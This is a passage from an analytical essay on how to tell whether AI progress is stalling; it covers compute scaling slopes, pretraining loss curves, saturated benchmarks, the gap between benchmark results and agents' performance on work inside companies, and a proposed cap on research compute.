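A chart of the best score also combines results from different companies. nostalgebraist points out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, because OpenAI's models held the lead for a while afterwards. Similarly, the chart would keep rising if one company levelled off while another took over the lead.

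Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a capability scale on which one extra point always means the same improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer. A benchmark can usually rank two models, but it can't measure how much better one is. We would need such a scale to tell whether AI is accelerating or slowing down. A ranking is enough to test for a ceiling, which would mean that models with more compute no longer rank higher.

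### Plotting capability against compute

A better chart plots the time horizon against effective compute, with both axes on a log scale. The slope shows how strongly the time horizon responds to compute. The table compares a ceiling with a slowdown caused by compute. Both cases start from the slope of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues measured.

| Case | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth in time horizon per year | Slope |
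|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms both improve | 30× | 4.6× | 0.45 |
| Compute stops growing, algorithms still improve | 6× | 2.2× | 0.45 |
| Agents near a ceiling | 30× | 1.2× | 0.05 |

Both of the lower rows look like a slowdown when progress is plotted over time. When it is plotted against compute, the middle row still follows the old line. Agents there improve as much as before for a given increase in compute, but compute is growing more slowly, so more chips would speed up progress again. In the bottom row the line has gone flat, and more chips would be largely wasted until someone found a better method.

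Measuring agent performance against effective compute can hide a stall. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one. If better algorithms stopped improving agents after hardware gains ran out, estimated effective compute would stop rising too, so the slope of performance against it would look unchanged. A test has to hold either physical compute or algorithms fixed and vary the other.

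To test whether more compute would help, a developer can train models of several sizes with the same methods. It can do this even if its stock of chips has stopped growing, because the test models can be smaller than its best one. If capability rises steeply from a hundredth of the usual compute to a tenth, and just as steeply from a tenth to the full amount, more chips would very likely help. If the last step gains almost nothing, the method is probably near its limit, unless the developer ran short of training text, as may have happened with the largest Llama model.

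The range of sizes has to be wide. With a slope of 0.45, ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer. If each of two measurements could be off by a factor of two, their ratio could easily be off by a factor of 2.7, so a tenfold increase might be inconclusive. A hundredfold increase should make the horizon about eight times longer, a change METR would almost certainly detect.

A developer can test algorithmic progress by training models with the same amount of compute but methods from different years. Patel and Han (2026) did this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

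Better data made training 12 times as efficient over those six years, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9 times per year. That yearly rate is well below the usual estimates for leading models, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, unpublished methods and improvements that help only at scale.

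A ceiling might come from a shortage of training text. Patel and Han note that people are not producing another internet, so the main source of these gains would run out if AI-written text turned out to be a poor substitute. They have no particular reason to expect this. They also think data quality may matter less for large models, which can absorb more mediocre text without harm.

It's also unclear which compute to count. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used modest training runs, and Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Such models would seem to improve without more compute if we plotted their progress against training compute alone. A full account would also have to include the compute used for experiments, data generation and inference for each model.

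### What each view predicts

Suppose growth in compute has slowed sharply. The four views then lead to different expectations.

| Observation | Compute view | Software view | New-platform view | Training-methods view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains at fixed training compute | Shrink as experiments stop growing | Continue, and speed up if r is above 1 | Shrink until new hardware arrives | Shrink until someone finds a new way of learning |
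| Returns to extra inference compute | Steady, but few customers can afford more | Steady, and cheaper each year | Steady, and much cheaper on new hardware | Fade on work that needs judgment |
| Tasks that software can't check | Slow down along with other tasks | Keep improving | Slow down, then recover | Level off, even if compute grows |
| Pretraining loss | Falls more slowly | Keeps falling | Falls faster again on new hardware | Flattens as text runs out, or falls without helping agents much |
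| Chip price-performance | Largely sets the pace | Matters little | Stalls for CMOS, then rises on another platform | Matters little |
| New platform runs a full-size model | Would restart fast progress | Would help, but isn't necessary | Happens within years of a CMOS stall | Makes the same limited agents cheaper |

Measuring gains at fixed training compute is the best way to separate the compute view from the software view, but only if experimental compute is also held fixed. Both views can explain Anthropic's recent progress, because its total compute kept growing even though most of its training runs were modest.

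The training-methods view is the easiest to test early, because nobody has to wait for chip progress to stall. It would gain strong support if agents kept getting better at programming and mathematics for several years while their research judgment did not improve, and it would be seriously weakened if judgment improved at a similar rate. METR's tests in 2025 and 2026 showed some improvement in judgment, but they covered only a few tasks.

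New hardware is the hardest of the six signs to interpret. A new platform that ran a full-size model cheaply would prove that a stall in CMOS need not be permanent. The lack of such a platform is only weak evidence of a lasting ceiling, because investors have had good reason to keep buying GPUs instead of funding alternatives.

### How long a change would have to last

AI progress is uneven, so a flat year is weak evidence of a lasting ceiling. About 18 months passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model. Chip price-performance barely rose from 2023 to mid-2024, then rose quickly. These lulls give a rough idea of how long to wait before concluding that progress has hit a ceiling.

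| Observation | What would count | Reasonable minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains at fixed training compute | Almost none at several companies | 2 years | Important methods arrive irregularly |
| Returns to inference compute | Ten times as much adds almost nothing | 1 year, over two generations of models | Testers can repeat this quickly |
| Tasks that software can't check | No gain while other tasks improve | 2 years | Few tasks, scored by people |
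| Pretraining loss | Flat at several companies while training compute grows at least tenfold | 3 years | OpenAI's loss barely moved for nearly 3 years, then fell fast |
| Chip price-performance | Gains under 10% a year | 4 years | This covers about two generations of chips |
| New platform | Lower total cost on a full-size model | 1 year of commercial use | Demonstrations often leave out part of the system |

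These periods could be shorter if several trends changed together. A ceiling would be plausible well before the third year if agents at companies that use different methods stopped improving with larger training runs and with longer reasoning in the same year.

Measurement error limits how soon a slowdown could be detected. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its capabilities index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Against a trend of 14 points a year, a complete halt would take about four months to open a gap larger than that uncertainty, and a halving of progress would take about eight.

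### What the published loss curves add

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining loss for their models, including unreleased ones, which gave outsiders some of the missing data. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, lists Anthropic's figures next to scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Index score |
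|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Fall 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The loss of Anthropic's models did not change for eight months, but their scores rose by more than ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, 0.904, but o1 scored about 15 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Loss measures only pretraining, and these gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, so a flat loss curve is poor evidence that agents have stopped improving.

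A given fall in loss does not produce a fixed gain in capability either. The score rose 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the loss fell by 0.002 in the first step and by 0.011, more than five times as much, in the second. Cotra and Denain found that loss at OpenAI began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026, yet 机器之心 reports that METR saw no comparable speed-up in the capabilities index.

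The curves are still useful evidence about pretraining. Loss had leveled off at both companies but then started falling again, so neither plateau was a ceiling. Anthropic's recent speed-up is less certain than OpenAI's because it depends on an unreleased model. Among released models, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.025 a year on average between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026 with a loss of 0.250. From then until November, it fell at a rate of about 0.04 a year.

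Nobody knows how far the loss can still fall, because the scaling law has a floor and neither company's curve shows where it is. Going from 0.237 to 0.225 cuts Anthropic's loss by 5%, but if the floor were 0.2, the same drop would be about a third of the loss that training could still remove. The two companies' numbers aren't comparable, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens.

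Both companies also plotted loss against time. A plot of loss against training compute, which Raschka would like to see, would be much more informative. Lower loss at the same compute would be evidence of better methods, while a fall along the old scaling curve would mean that OpenAI had simply trained larger models.

### Full marks and other measurement problems

A benchmark creates an artificial ceiling when models get nearly everything right, because later models can't score much higher, however good they are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench.

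Even real gains are hard to see when benchmark scores are near 100%. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, going from 98% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 67%. But on a test of 100 questions, the first gain is a single question, so one faulty question would hide it.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. The software developer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the default scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The choice of test can matter just as much. Astra only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but it scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Sol had scored 78.5%. Someone who saw only the index result might have reported a plateau.

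Time horizons have no maximum, but they become unreliable when too few tasks are hard enough to challenge the model. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The METR author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thought it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

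Some of METR's measurement choices are conventions. Using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean would raise the human times by about 25%, and timing top engineers instead of the professionals METR hired would lower them. If METR applies the same choices throughout, they shift every model's result by a similar amount and don't change the doubling time. But changing the method partway through could look like a jump or a stall in progress.

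A more serious bias comes from the tasks. METR needs software to grade most of them, so its tests may favor the work that agents practice most in reinforcement learning. Time horizons might keep rising for years even if agents had reached a ceiling on other work.

High reliability is even harder to track. Estimating a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different and almost error-free tasks at each length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

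### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use agents. Naam converted capabilities index scores into time horizons at 80% success. For the same models, these horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's.

The gap was even larger for the best model available on September 1. The benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's 80% horizon of roughly 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of roughly 9 minutes.

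The 80% standard accounts for part of the gap. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them in October, so their 50% horizon was probably two hours or more. A working week is still perhaps 10 to 20 times longer.

Critics have replied that the index is a poor basis for estimating time horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The last objection matters a lot when the standard is 80% success. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks, agents would have to finish 94% of the others to reach that standard, and if 25% were impossible, they could never reach it. Staff also tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

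A growing gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on real work would suggest a ceiling rather than a pause. A constant 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, so at the current pace real work would follow the same path as the benchmarks, about 18 months behind. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continued for a few years, agents could level off at real work while their benchmark results kept improving. But four months of data from one company are too little to establish such a trend, and the mix of tasks may have changed during that time.

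### Unreleased models and deliberate delays

Outsiders also see progress late. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. Its best internal model in November scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, or about three months of progress at the 29 points a year that METR measured for Anthropic's recent models. If companies waited longer to release their best models, public scores would flatten even if progress had not slowed.

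Companies may also slow down on purpose. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At Anthropic's recent pace, six weeks of progress is about three points, too few to distinguish from measurement error. A year's delay would be obvious on any chart, and someone who did not know the reason could easily mistake it for a ceiling.

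Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on common limits for pretraining loss and stay below them until they can monitor their models well enough. Loss curves would then flatten because of the agreement. Kaplan objects that developers could make their loss look worse than it is, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of training. They would lose almost nothing by doing this, since customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, so agents might keep improving while the loss curve stayed flat.

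### A cap on research compute as an experiment

A limit on compute would mislead anyone who judged progress only by how much time had passed, but it would be the nearest thing to a controlled test of what happens when compute runs short. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, describes such a limit. Companies would log what every chip was doing and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. They would then move most of their compute from improving AI to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

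In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in its details.

Going from 64% to 15% would cut this company's research compute to less than a quarter of its previous level. If algorithmic progress is proportional to experimental compute, a sixfold annual gain would fall to about 1.5-fold. If compute has a weight of only 0.45, as in Tadepalli's formula, and research labor stays the same, the gain would fall to about 2.5-fold. These outcomes differ enough that a year or two of results could distinguish them.

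The cap would be a cleaner test than a hardware stall, which would probably arrive gradually and scare off investors at the same time. The cap would start on a known date, and companies would have the same chips and staff as before. If some companies did not join, researchers could compare them with those that did. If the companies that joined returned to their old pace when the cap ended, that would show the slowdown was a pause.

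The experiment would have flaws. The cap would reduce both the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute for their experiments, so it could not show how well one replaces the other. Companies would know about the cap in advance and could rush their largest experiments. They would also enter the period with untried ideas, which might keep progress going for a while. A sudden cut in compute is a harsher shock than an end to its growth.

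The audited records might be the most valuable part, because they would let researchers place each model at the right point on the compute axis, which they can't do today. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a step in that direction. It proposes that companies report how they divide their compute and how much of their research is done by AI, and it gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

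### How governments' scenarios treat a stall

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, considered both a stall and a slowdown. The paper sets out four scenarios and assigns them no probabilities, because neither its authors nor the experts they consulted could rule any of them out on the evidence.

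| Scenario | What happens after 2025 | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Existing methods reach fundamental limits, and nobody finds a successor | Tasks that take people hours, with a lot of help |
| Progress slows | Deep learning matures and the easy gains run out | Clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Rapid gains go on | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
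| Progress accelerates | Dramatic advances | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work |

In both pessimistic scenarios, progress slows because of limits in the methods rather than the chips. In the stall scenario, it hits the kind of ceiling LeCun and Sutskever expect, and only an invention as important as the transformer would end the stall. Hobbs and colleagues treat compute as a separate uncertainty. They cite an estimate that training runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's will be feasible by 2030, with power shortages starting to slow growth around then. They also note that better algorithms may depend on growing compute.

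The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and has no group for a complete stall.

The OECD paper uses evidence up to October 2025. We can now rule out a stall beginning that year, though one could still begin later, from a higher level. On METR's tests, agents have already reached the level that the paper's slowdown scenario gives for 2030. But when OpenAI's staff give agents tasks that take a person two to four hours, the agents still fail at about half of them, which is closer to the OECD's description of a stall.
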